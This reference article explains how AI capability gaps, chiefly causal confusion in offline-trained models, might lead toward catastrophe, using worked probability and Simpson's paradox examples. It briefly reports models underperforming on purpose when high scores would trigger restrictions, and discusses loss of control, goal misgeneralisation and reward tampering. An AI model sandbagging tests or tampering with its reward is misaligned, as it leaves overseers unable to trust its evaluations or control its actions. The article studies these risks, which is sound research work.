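# From AI capability failures to existential risk: how a capability gap becomes a safety concern

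## What a capability gap is, and what must hold for it to threaten humanity

A capability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is a task or kind of reasoning at which a system does worse than its use requires or its other abilities suggest. Such gaps are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes current abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from a basic error partway through a long task. These failures cost money and sometimes injure people. Some researchers argue that under certain conditions they could also lead towards an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

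It is odd to argue that a capability gap could threaten humanity, because the best-known case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI starts from too much ability. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) sets out that case in three steps. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed, since goal-directed systems are useful and training may produce them unintentionally. Second, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, a population of such systems could take control of the future, either quickly, through superior technology and strategy, or slowly, by gaining more power and resources than people have.

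Grace outlined the argument in order to criticize it, and some of her objections are that a system might be less consistent or less driven than the argument requires. For instance, she imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes. There is no reason to expect it to discover strange new ways to get a tidy house, or to keep pursuing one in circumstances its designers never considered. Within this argument, such shortfalls reduce the risk. To show that a shortfall is dangerous, we need a different argument, in which people have already put the system in charge of something, so it never has to outwit anybody.

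### Capability failure, alignment failure and the size of the harm

A capability failure occurs when a system tries to do what people wanted but cannot, while an alignment failure occurs when it competently does something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction between mistakes and misalignment. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical work. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line, not knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes an outage. The outage would count as misalignment if the agent had known what would happen and gone ahead against its developer's intent.

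An ignorant agent and a misaligned one can cause the same blackout, but the remedies differ. Greater capability fixes the ignorant agent but may make the misaligned one harder to stop. In practice, the two failures can be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues use "know" so broadly that it covers an instinctive bias picked up in training, and causal confusion (treating something that merely accompanies an outcome as its cause) can give a system either a mistaken picture of the world or the wrong goal.

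A catastrophe does enormous damage, but it is existential only if humanity never recovers. If a pandemic killed a tenth of the world's population and the survivors rebuilt, it would be catastrophic but not existential. Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity. This includes existential harm, so anything that makes severe harm unlikely makes existential harm even less likely.

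### One shortfall, two opposite inferences

Suppose testers find that a model reasons badly about how a power grid responds when somebody opens a switch. Engineers might conclude from this that the model could not plan an attack on the grid, or that nobody should let it run the grid, and both conclusions may be right.

The first engineer argues that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Developers rely on such inability arguments. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that uses tests for dangerous capabilities to show that a system lacks the means to cause the harm in question. This reasoning applies when the harm requires success at the task the system is bad at. The second engineer's conclusion, that the system cannot be trusted, applies when failure is enough to cause the harm because the system already has the job. For example,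 a system that operates the power grid has already been given the access that an attacker would need skill to gain.

Both readings of one weakness appear within a few pages of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its discussion of reliability treats the rising failure rate of AI agents on longer tasks as a defect that limits their use. Its discussion of loss of control treats the same weakness as a reason why agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that such a scenario would need. (That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, and the same pages put the doubling time for the length of task that agents can handle at about seven months.)

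The two inferences also need different evidence. To show that a system cannot do harm, testers must find the best it can do with any prompt and any tool, over as many attempts as an attacker would get. To show that people can rely on it, they must measure how often it fails in ordinary use. An average score is not enough to show either, and a low score does not rule out harm. Suppose a model succeeds at some intrusion one time in ten. If it gets 20 independent attempts and its failures have no consequences, it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. That model is dangerous as an attacker, though the same success rate would make it far too unreliable to operate a grid.

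### Six assumptions

For a capability gap to end in existential catastrophe, a series of conditions must hold. The six below are a synthesis made for this reference, not a published framework, so that readers can ask the same questions about very different cases. Someone else might reasonably divide the series differently.

1. The gap is genuine. A model that misjudges which of two drugs cured a patient goes on misjudging it however a doctor puts the question. If a better prompt, an added tool or different surrounding software (together known as elicitation) makes the errors vanish, the fault lay in the test. A low score can mislead in another way too: in some experiments models have scored below their usual level on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions.

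2. The gap lasts until somebody relies on the system for something serious. A blind spot in a coding assistant, say, is still there when its successor goes to work at a water utility. A successor that passes the relevant tests before it gets the post refutes this. The recent record is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fabricated answers became less likely during 2025, while mistakes on complex tasks remained common.

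3. The system is competent in other respects. Good examination results get a medical model into a clinic, where its one weak spot can hurt someone. Leading models do now pass medical examinations, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions put to them. The assumption fails if the weakness turns out to spoil the system's general performance so badly that nobody wants to use it.

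4. People entrust the system with something consequential. It opens and closes the switches on the grid, where an earlier version only advised the operators. The features to inspect are how critical the surrounding process is, what channels the system has for affecting it, and which actions it has permission to take. An inventory showing that everything it does is advisory, minor or easy to reverse would refute the assumption.

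5. Its errors go uncaught. A tired radiologist signs off a wrong reading because it is fluent and confident. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI's erroneous suggestions less often when correction took extra effort, and less often when they were well disposed towards AI. A second AI system is a poor check if the two have correlated errors, that is, if they tend to go wrong on the same items. What would count against this assumption is a trial in which reviewers or automatic checks catch nearly every planted error of the relevant kind, and catch it in time.

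6. The harm is unrecoverable. An error that started a war nobody survived would qualify; one that blacked out a country for a week would not. A credible account of how the survivors would rebuild refutes the assumption for a given case. Humanity has no past example of it holding, so any estimate here rests on argument and on smaller disasters.

Refuting one assumption rules out only the route from a capability gap to existential risk that depends on it. For example, a hospital catching its model's errors doesn't show whether the checks at a missile-warning centre work.

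### What the multiplication shows

A calculation with invented numbers makes the structure easier to see. Say the probability that a gap is genuine is 0.9. Given that, say it lasts with probability 0.5; given both, the system is otherwise competent with probability 0.8; and so on down the list, each number assuming that everything before it has come true. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00054,

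or about 1 in 1,850. No measurement stands behind any of these figures.

The answer depends most on the last two terms, which multiply to 0.003, while the first four multiply to 0.18. Making the first four certain would raise the answer less than sixfold, to 0.003. Raising the last term alone from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase it tenfold, and a careful person could defend either value. If honest estimates of the last term run from 0.0001 to 0.1, the answer runs from about 5 in a million to about 5 in a thousand, even if researchers have measured the other terms exactly. Experiments on AI systems mostly bear on the early terms, so they do little to narrow this range.

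The terms are also not independent. Competence elsewhere makes people readier to give a system responsibility, and it makes the remaining errors harder to spot because they appear among many correct answers, in the same confident tone. An estimate of the fifth term based on deployments of every kind might be 0.3 when the right figure for trusted systems in important posts is 0.6, making the estimate too low by a factor of two. Dependence can also lower a later term. Engineers have had time to find a gap that is real and lasting, and they may keep the system away from the work it does badly. Each term should therefore be estimated on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold, because otherwise dividing a risk into enough steps can make it look tiny.

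The figure of 0.00054 covers a single route. Ten independent routes of the same size, through different gaps or institutions, would together come to about 0.0054. The total would be lower if the routes overlapped, because adding them would count the same failure more than once.

### Rare errors in heavy use

Repeated use can make a rare error likely, though it does less to make a catastrophe likely. Suppose a system makes a certain dangerous error once in a million uses. Over a million independent uses, the probability that it makes the error at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Over three million uses, the probability is about 95%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI. If each of them used such a system once, there would be about a thousand such errors.

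Here too, the result depends on errors being independent. Suppose instead that all million uses put the same question to identical copies of a model that always gives the same answer, so either every copy errs or none does. With the same average error rate, the chance of any error falls from 63% to one in a million, but any error would occur a million times at once. The expected number of errors is one in both cases. In the second case the errors are clustered, and clustered errors are the ones that overwhelm repair crews, backup systems and human reviewers.

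Wrong answers repeated in a thousand places could cause an existential catastrophe only if a single one could do irreversible damage, or if the damage accumulates faster than people can undo it. An advantage of frequent errors is that people notice them and fix the cause.

Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from AI mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave it outside their paper's scope. They argue that standard safety engineering works well where there is no adversary, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on machine mistakes. Their four remedies closely match the checklist. Improving the system's abilities closes the gap before it matters. Restricting where the system is used means that nobody entrusts it with extreme stakes. Software shields that verify its actions catch errors,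 and staged deployment reveals errors while they are still small.

The argument is strong against sudden disasters with a single cause, but it has two weaknesses. It defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, which excludes damage that builds up slowly across many systems. Its comparison with human error also depends on humans varying in the mistakes they make. A thousand copies of one model might all misread a dial in the same way, which a thousand grid operators would not, although the evidence for correlated failures among deployed agents is thin so far. All four remedies also depend on somebody paying for them.

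### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk have long divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that people cause by using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, and accidents are harms from systems that behave in ways nobody intended. A capability failure looks like an accident. David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that this division leaves out most of the danger. He argued that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the developers, some of whom almost certainly knew better. Calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and many people will accept some risk to it in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural", as with climate change, though he offers no estimate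 to support the proportion.

The structural perspective comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observe that talk of accidents and misuse focuses on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. A structural account looks at the incentives and surroundings that made such a step likely, because changing one person's behaviour would often barely change the risk. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

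The main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash a plain capability failure. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit at the time. This competitive pressure affected the fifth of the six assumptions, because it led engineers to remove the check that would have caught the error. Competition can also affect the fourth, by pushing organisations to hand over responsibility before a system is ready for it.

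Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, disagreed with Krueger's complaint. He replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" is the word that sounds as if nobody was at fault. Krueger called this a good point and said he could see a rhetorical case against the structural framing. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wanted to keep distinguishing an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does what they never wanted. But he also gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries at war each tell an AI to win, both systems do as they were told, and the humans on both sides die in the crossfire. He and Krueger eventually agreed that accident and misuse are a poor dichotomy for existential risk. Krueger has said he objects more to the pairing than to either word.

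For capability gaps, the distinction is useful in practice because "accident" directs attention to the model and its error rate, while "structural" directs it to why an institution uses the model anyway and drops the safeguards. Those reasons bear on the assumptions that an engineer cannot test in a laboratory.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related three-way division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions. Reliability failures include fabricated legal precedents, arithmetic errors, failures to infer basic causal relationships and breakdowns on unfamiliar inputs. Their documented harms include misdiagnoses and financial losses. Loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report discusses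 extinction under loss of control, as an outcome that some experts find plausible and others dismiss.

The two entries require nearly opposite things of a system. A severe loss of control would need capabilities well beyond those of the systems surveyed, a propensity to use them against human oversight, and a deployment that gave the system the opportunity. An unreliable system in a critical role meets only the last of these conditions. This case is closer to what the same survey calls passive loss of control, in which society relies on AI for so many decisions that people lose control of events without any system taking it from them. The survey distinguishes that scenario from active loss of control and covers similar ones, in part, under risks to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic.

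## Causal confusion: from misleading correlations to wrong decisions

Causal confusion does little harm in a system that only forecasts. A forecaster can use umbrellas in the street to predict rain without knowing whether rain makes people carry umbrellas or the other way around. But a system that tried to end a drought by handing out umbrellas would fail. So this capability gap becomes dangerous mainly when people let the system act, which is the fourth of the six assumptions.

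In 2022, Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that the standard way of training large models may leave them causally confused, and that neither more data nor more varied data would fix this. They were challenging the scaling hypothesis, which holds that models keep improving smoothly as developers increase data, computing power and model size, while keeping the same simple training method. They noted that many people thought scaling might produce AGI within five to ten years. Kirk and Krueger presented their argument as a possibility and invited disagreement.

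### From average error to a changed situation

The argument starts from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a principle behind nearly all machine learning. Developers collect a fixed set of n examples, each pairing an input x with the right answer y. They also choose a loss function L, which measures how bad a prediction is. Training then looks for the model f with the lowest average loss on those examples:

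R(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next word or piece of a word. The loss grows as the model gives the true next word a lower probability. Kirk and Krueger call this kind of training offline learning because the data are fixed in advance. In online learning, the system's behaviour affects what data it gets.

A feature that improves prediction lowers the average loss whether it causes the outcome, results from it or shares a cause with it. A shared cause is called a confounder. If the dataset doesn't record the confounder, the strength of the correlation depends on how common it was where people gathered the data. The correlation then changes when people use the model somewhere the confounder is more or less common.

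A model that makes decisions causes such a change itself, whereas one that only observes might seldom encounter it. In the training data, other people set the variables for their own reasons. Once the model sets them on a different basis, the old correlations may no longer hold. Kirk and Krueger borrow the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant may default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction has become one of the causes of the outcome it predicts, an effect that offline training never had to account for.

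### Shorts, ice cream and sun

In one example, a person wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines, and a model has data on the clothes and purchases but not the weather. Kirk and Krueger give someone in shorts a 90% chance of buying ice cream in sun and a 25% chance otherwise. To complete the calculation, we can assume that the sun shines half the time, that people wear shorts 90% of the time in sun and 10% otherwise, and that shorts have no effect on ice cream purchases, so the same 90% and 25% apply whatever people wear.

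Seeing shorts makes sun more likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(sun | shorts) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9,

and therefore

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.835.

Among people not wearing shorts, the chance of sun is only 0.1, so P(ice cream | no shorts) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.315.

Now suppose an ice-cream seller hands out shorts and everybody puts them on. The notation for this is do(shorts), meaning that somebody sets the variable by acting on it. The weather no longer decides who wears shorts, so shorts no longer carry any news about the weather, and the chance of sun stays at 0.5:

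P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575.

The probability of a sale is also 0.575 if everyone's shorts are taken away. A seller who mistakes the correlation for a causal effect expects shorts to add 520 sales per thousand people (835 minus 315), but shorts have no effect on sales.

The same figures show why training favours the confused model. Under squared-error loss, a model that ignores clothes and always forecasts 0.575 has an average loss of about 0.244 on the dataset, and it correctly predicts what would happen if everyone got free shorts. A model that forecasts 0.835 for people in shorts and 0.315 for the rest has an average loss of about 0.177, so ERM selects it. Once the seller has put everyone in shorts, the second model forecasts 0.835 for the whole town and its loss rises to about 0.312, which is higher than the first model's 0.244.

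More varied data do not help much either. Suppose people in a cloudier town have the same habits but see the sun only a tenth of the time. The next table compares the two towns and a dataset that takes half its records from each.

| Data | Chance of sun | Ice cream among people in shorts | Ice cream among people without | Ice cream after handing everyone shorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny town | 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.315 | 0.575 |
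| Dull town | 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.258 | 0.315 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.280 | 0.445 |

(0.575 and 0.315 each appear twice, in different columns, only because of the numbers chosen for the example.) A model trained on both towns forecasts 0.766 for a person in shorts, which is too low for the sunny town and too high for the dull one. Even infinitely many records would only make the estimate of 0.766 more precise. Kirk and Krueger conclude that developers must either match the training data to the mix of conditions in which people will use the model, or label each record with where it came from.

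Labels would help a forecaster more than they would help the seller. With labels, the model can learn 0.835 for one town and 0.575 for the other, and both figures are correct for predicting sales from observation alone. In the sunny town, though, it would still put the value of free shorts at 520 sales per thousand. Labels fix the failure caused by a change of climate, but not the one caused by acting on the wrong variable. Fixing that requires data on the weather itself, an experiment, or some other source of knowledge about what causes what.

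The post mistakenly computes P(ice cream | shorts) by weighting the two rates by P(sun) instead of P(sun | shorts). When P(sun) is 0.5, this gives 0.575, which correctly answers the seller's question but isn't the correlation a model would learn. The post's conclusion still holds because P(sun | shorts) also depends on the climate, at 0.9 in the sunny town and 0.5 in the dull one.

### A brake light, and a box with a frog in it

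Researchers had already met this problem in systems that learn by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a driving example to explain why such a system can do worse when it is given more information. Two networks learn from recordings of a human driver. One gets a view of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard masked. Pedestrians, the light and braking all go together in the recordings, so the first network can fit the data by braking whenever the light is on. But when the network itself is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians. The second network has to attend to the pedestrians and drives well.

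Their experiments had the same design as that illustration. They used five standard tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a simulated hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the learner also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among its inputs or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen was left unchanged. The networks had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations. Learners that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. Every learner had almost no error on held-out expert data. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action had the lower error on those data but scored worse in play, so a developer who chose between the two by held-out error would have picked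 the worse player.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's published results on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more human interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the spreads around the intervention and collision figures overlap, and nobody had tested directly whether causal confusion explained the gap.

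Their remedy was to let the learner experiment. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they trained a single network that could act on any chosen set, ran it with different sets, and kept the set that earned the most reward. In the hill and hopping robot tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance after tens of trial runs and picked out the true causes. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs on the hopping robot. The remedy also raised scores in the three Atari games, where asking the expert questions instead did not work. De Haan and colleagues tried it only in fairly simple artificial settings, and it needs inputs already separated into meaningful variables, which a camera image or a page of text doesn't provide.

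Causal confusion is still a problem in robotics. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot on scenes that included six irrelevant cubes, always in the same colours and places, then tested it on the same task in changed surroundings. A method designed to ignore such distractions succeeded between 82% and 96% of the time, depending on the change.

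A second line of work concerns what a model infers from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations*, by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), describes a hypothetical fast-food assistant that answers "cheeseburgers" when a customer asks what is on the menu. It accepts the customer's correction that the menu is tacos, but answers "cheeseburgers" again the next time the customer asks. The paper explains this fault with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model then learns from records that show the expert's choice and the result, but not what the expert knew.

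As a forecaster the model is perfect. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because an expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there. Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it computes

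P(prize | opens box 1) = 1,

and it would have computed the same for box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which says nothing about where the prize was:

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion, since the model takes its own action as evidence about the world, and repetition can make it worse. In a demonstration, they gave a model five slot-machine arms, one of which paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The model had learned from an expert who pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. When the model treated its past pulls as the expert's, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three runs. These six runs of 20 pulls each illustrate the mechanism but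 are too few to measure how often it would occur.

A language model is in a similar position whenever it continues a text that it partly wrote. The people who wrote its training data had intentions and information that they left unstated, and their words were evidence of both. The model's own words are not evidence of this kind, but in ordinary prediction the model treats them as if they were, so an early mistake can lead it to infer a different author or task and continue the text accordingly. If people then publish the output and it ends up in the next training set, retraining reinforces the mistake.

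Ortega and colleagues found a solution for settings where an expert can show the learner, at every step it reaches, what the expert would have done, but not for learning from a fixed set of recordings. They argued that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would not be enough, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced how often each sequence occurred. They added that the problem hardly matters when the observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew, because conditioning and intervening then give nearly the same answer.

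Kirk and Krueger call delusions a perfect example of causal confusion from offline training. The two are related but not the same, and Ortega and colleagues describe their problem as unrelated to the one caused by observational confounding. De Haan's driving model learns to attend to the wrong object, while the model in the box example represents the expert correctly and fails only when it acts in the expert's place.

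### What confusion does to ability and to aims

Causal confusion limits a model's capability because the model predicts badly, and therefore plans badly, where the correlations it learned no longer hold. Kirk and Krueger add that a model that lost its confusion during later training might improve suddenly across many situations at once. Forecasts based on smooth scaling trends would miss such a jump, or a stall if the confusion never went away.

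Causal confusion becomes an alignment problem when a system is confused about what it is supposed to pursue. Suppose a hospital's records show a signed discharge form for every patient who recovers, and only for those patients. A system trained to promote recovery might become very good at getting forms signed. Kirk and Krueger class this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal. They also describe systems that earn their reward by changing something they weren't meant to change. For instance, a news recommender might get more clicks by changing what its readers want than by finding what they already want.

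*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* provides some experimental evidence that the reward itself can be causally confused. In three simulated robot tasks (reaching for a point, feeding a person and scratching an itch), a reward model learned from pairs of recorded movements that someone had ranked, and causal confusion appeared in all three. Kirk and Krueger warned against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this, because the reward models had little data and no pretraining, and a learner that starts from scratch on a hard task often generalises badly for reasons unrelated to preferences.

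Overall, Kirk and Krueger were more worried about alignment than about capability. They believed many researchers expected scaling to produce systems that are highly competent, understand human concepts, and reason with those concepts. They thought causal confusion was likely to prevent systems from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent them from understanding those concepts, and even less likely to prevent high competence, though still likely enough to be worth considering.

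The ordering makes sense given what each achievement requires. Much useful work requires only good predictions in familiar conditions, which correlations can provide. Understanding a concept may amount to using the word correctly and recognising instances of it. To reason with the concept, a system must base its decisions on the concept itself, even when the usual signs of it are misleading. Suppose a company's records show harm to customers almost entirely through complaints. A model could define harm as well as any lawyer and predict which products will generate complaints. Once it runs the complaints department, it could still count a drop in complaints as a reduction in harm when complaints fell only because customers couldn't find the form.

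If Kirk and Krueger are right, a model's competence does not protect people from its causal confusion. They compare this flaw to adversarial examples, small alterations to an input that make a model misclassify it. Researchers have known about that weakness for years without solving it, and companies have deployed the models anyway. A causally confused model could similarly be powerful and widely used, while alignment researchers who tested it in familiar conditions grew too confident that its good behaviour would carry over to unfamiliar ones.

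The argument is weaker on why ordinary confounders would cause anything so serious. One commenter tried to think of realistic examples and came up with the website a text came from and the memory limits of the computer a piece of code was written for. Neither seemed likely to cause more than poor answers. The same commenter thought a single hidden factor affecting the whole dataset would be more worrying than many local ones, because it could distort a model's basic categories. Nobody in the thread gave a convincing example of a confounder that would endanger people.

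### Whether text, inference or practice would remove it

Kirk and Krueger's own evidence that large models were confused was thin. They pointed to DALL-E 2, an image generator that had trouble drawing a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, possibly because stop signs in its training pictures were nearly always red. A commenter blamed CLIP, a component that had learned to match pictures with captions and had almost never needed to tell such similar scenes apart. The commenter thought a small change to CLIP's training would fix the problem. If the commenter was right, the example does not meet the first assumption, that the gap is genuine.

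A broader objection was that language models can learn about causes by reading. Their training text explains that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes the tides. A model that learned from this text might even make a reasonable guess at what happens when a model like itself starts acting in the world. People also learn most of their science from books rather than experiments. One participant countered that babies learn about causes by dropping things and testing their parents. The reply was that such play teaches simple physics, but people often fall for misleading correlations among several variables unless someone has taught them not to.

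Krueger's side of the exchange accepted that models would learn to imitate how humans talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They questioned whether models would do it robustly, and whether the knowledge models could state would govern how they reason. A model might explain perfectly why shorts don't cause ice cream sales and still rely on shorts when setting a price. When the other side cited GPT-3's success with mathematical word problems, Krueger's side replied that doing well on one set of problems differs from doing mathematics reliably. They were much more hopeful about models that can use outside tools, though still unsure what that would change inside the model.

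The objection has since grown stronger. Written text includes the results of many experiments, so a model trained on it has secondhand data about interventions. Researchers have also trained networks that infer causal relations from data containing unlabeled interventions. But *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models still make a causal error it calls "rung collapse", after the levels, or rungs, of causal reasoning, though at a rate of only 3.7% for GPT-5.2.

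Other commenters argued that a model may be able to infer a hidden confounder. A deep network can form its own variables, and if shorts, sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall together in its data, it may form one that works like "sun". Similarly, it might learn what Reddit text looks like from pages that name their source, then estimate whether an unlabelled passage came from Reddit. One commenter predicted that scaling would favour such discoveries, because large models compress their data and the true causal structure accounts for many more facts than any single misleading correlation.

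Kirk and Krueger answered that a network trained on fixed data can guess at hidden variables but can't tell which guess is right. The commenter had cited Gregor Mendel, who worked out the factors of heredity without ever seeing a gene, and they replied that Mendel had needed experiments. *Position* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for their caution. Models that predict text piece by piece can fit infinite data equally well and still differ from one another, unless the data cover every possible sequence. A perfect fit therefore doesn't guarantee the right structure, though training may still tend to find it, as the compression argument predicts. The degree of confusion also depends on how fully the data reveal the confounder. If a page also mentions the forecast, the date and people's sunglasses, the model can effectively infer the weather, and by the reasoning of Ortega and colleagues the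 confusion largely disappears.

Further training after deployment might cure a model's causal confusion by letting it learn from its early failures, but Kirk and Krueger argued that this depends on the type of training. If developers keep applying the same method to newer recordings, the model swaps old misleading correlations for new ones and performs well until conditions change again. In the shorts example, retraining on the dull town's records moves the forecast from 0.835 to 0.575, but shorts still look like a cause. Training in which the model acts and observes the results is different, though they left open whether it would be enough. They regarded the effect of further training as a central uncertainty in their argument.

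De Haan's experiments support the optimists, since a few dozen trial runs were enough to undo the confusion in small systems. Another commenter mentioned work suggesting that an image network often learns the right features alongside the misleading ones, so that retraining only its last layer is enough to make it use them. A later post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, used the same argument to predict further progress. If models lag because they learn to predict a static dataset instead of the results of their actions, then laboratories that train them through interaction should see them improve. Developers now train leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a reward for the result. The 2022 argument therefore applies less directly to these models than to a pure predictor, and it applies most directly in situations that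 this training doesn't cover.

### A capability problem, and the most capable systems

Kirk and Krueger gave two reasons for safety researchers not to leave causal confusion to companies, even if it makes systems less useful and companies therefore want to fix it. First, the solution might change models so much that alignment research on today's systems would no longer apply to them. Second, commercial research might focus on the many profitable abilities that don't need causal understanding, leaving the confusion in place. The second reason matters more for existential risk because it describes how the gap could last. But it is a guess about what companies will find profitable, and it looks weaker now that companies want to sell agents, which have to predict the effects of their actions.

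One commenter argued that causal confusion could lead to catastrophe. Every mind misjudges new situations, the commenter wrote, as people did when they put lead in petrol, and a superintelligence might misjudge something critical to human survival that it had no experience of, such as whether human consciousness matters. But the commenter thought this danger minor beside the other reasons to fear such a system. One of the two authors replied that they were instead arguing that scaling up offline training might yield confused models, which people would then probably not call AGI or superintelligence. A system that did deserve either name, the author wrote, would "almost by definition" not be causally confused.

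That reply rules out the most dramatic version of the story and puts the second and third of the six assumptions in tension. The more competent a system is in most other respects, the harder it is to believe that its confusion would last. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives this tension formal support by proving that an agent able to do well under a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

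Both assumptions can still hold if the confusion is partial, and the same author described it as a matter of degree. A system might identify causes correctly in conditions it has practiced in but get them wrong in a few it has never encountered. It would not be a superintelligence, but it could easily be good enough for somebody to put it in charge of a power grid. On this view, the danger lies in a middle range of ability, and how long the danger lasts depends on how quickly the system gets practice in the remaining conditions.

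Some conditions come up in practice much later than others. De Haan and colleagues remark that people may not be able to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a car learning to drive would need to see. Developers also can't stage a national blackout or the opening hours of a war a few dozen times to find out which signals were causes. Simulations can cover some of these conditions, provided that whoever builds them has the causes right. If causal confusion does survive in an otherwise capable system, it could plausibly do so in these conditions, but neither the experiments on games and robots nor the 2022 argument shows that it would lead to a disaster there, let alone an unrecoverable one.

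## How well current models reason about cause and effect

Kirk and Krueger had little evidence in 2022 that large models were causally confused. Researchers have since built many tests of causal reasoning, and the results bear on the first two of the six assumptions, that the gap is genuine and that it lasts. As of late 2026, many models can gather data and answer simple, clearly posed causal questions almost without error. They do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what to test, and they nearly always fail when a problem has two independent causes.

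### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of the modern study of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half of whom took a certain drug. Doctors gave it mostly to the young, who tend to recover anyway, and nothing except age influenced both the prescription and the recovery. (The numbers are invented.)

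| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 640 of 800 (80%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Old | 40 of 200 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| All | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

One question about association is "What percentage of the patients who took the drug recovered?" The answer is 68%, compared with 42% for patients who didn't take it, so the drug looks helpful.

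A question about intervention is "How many would recover if everybody took the drug?" Half the patients are young, so 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% would recover. If nobody took it, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% would. The drug is harmful, and it looked helpful only because age was a confounder, like the sun in the example of shorts and ice cream. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

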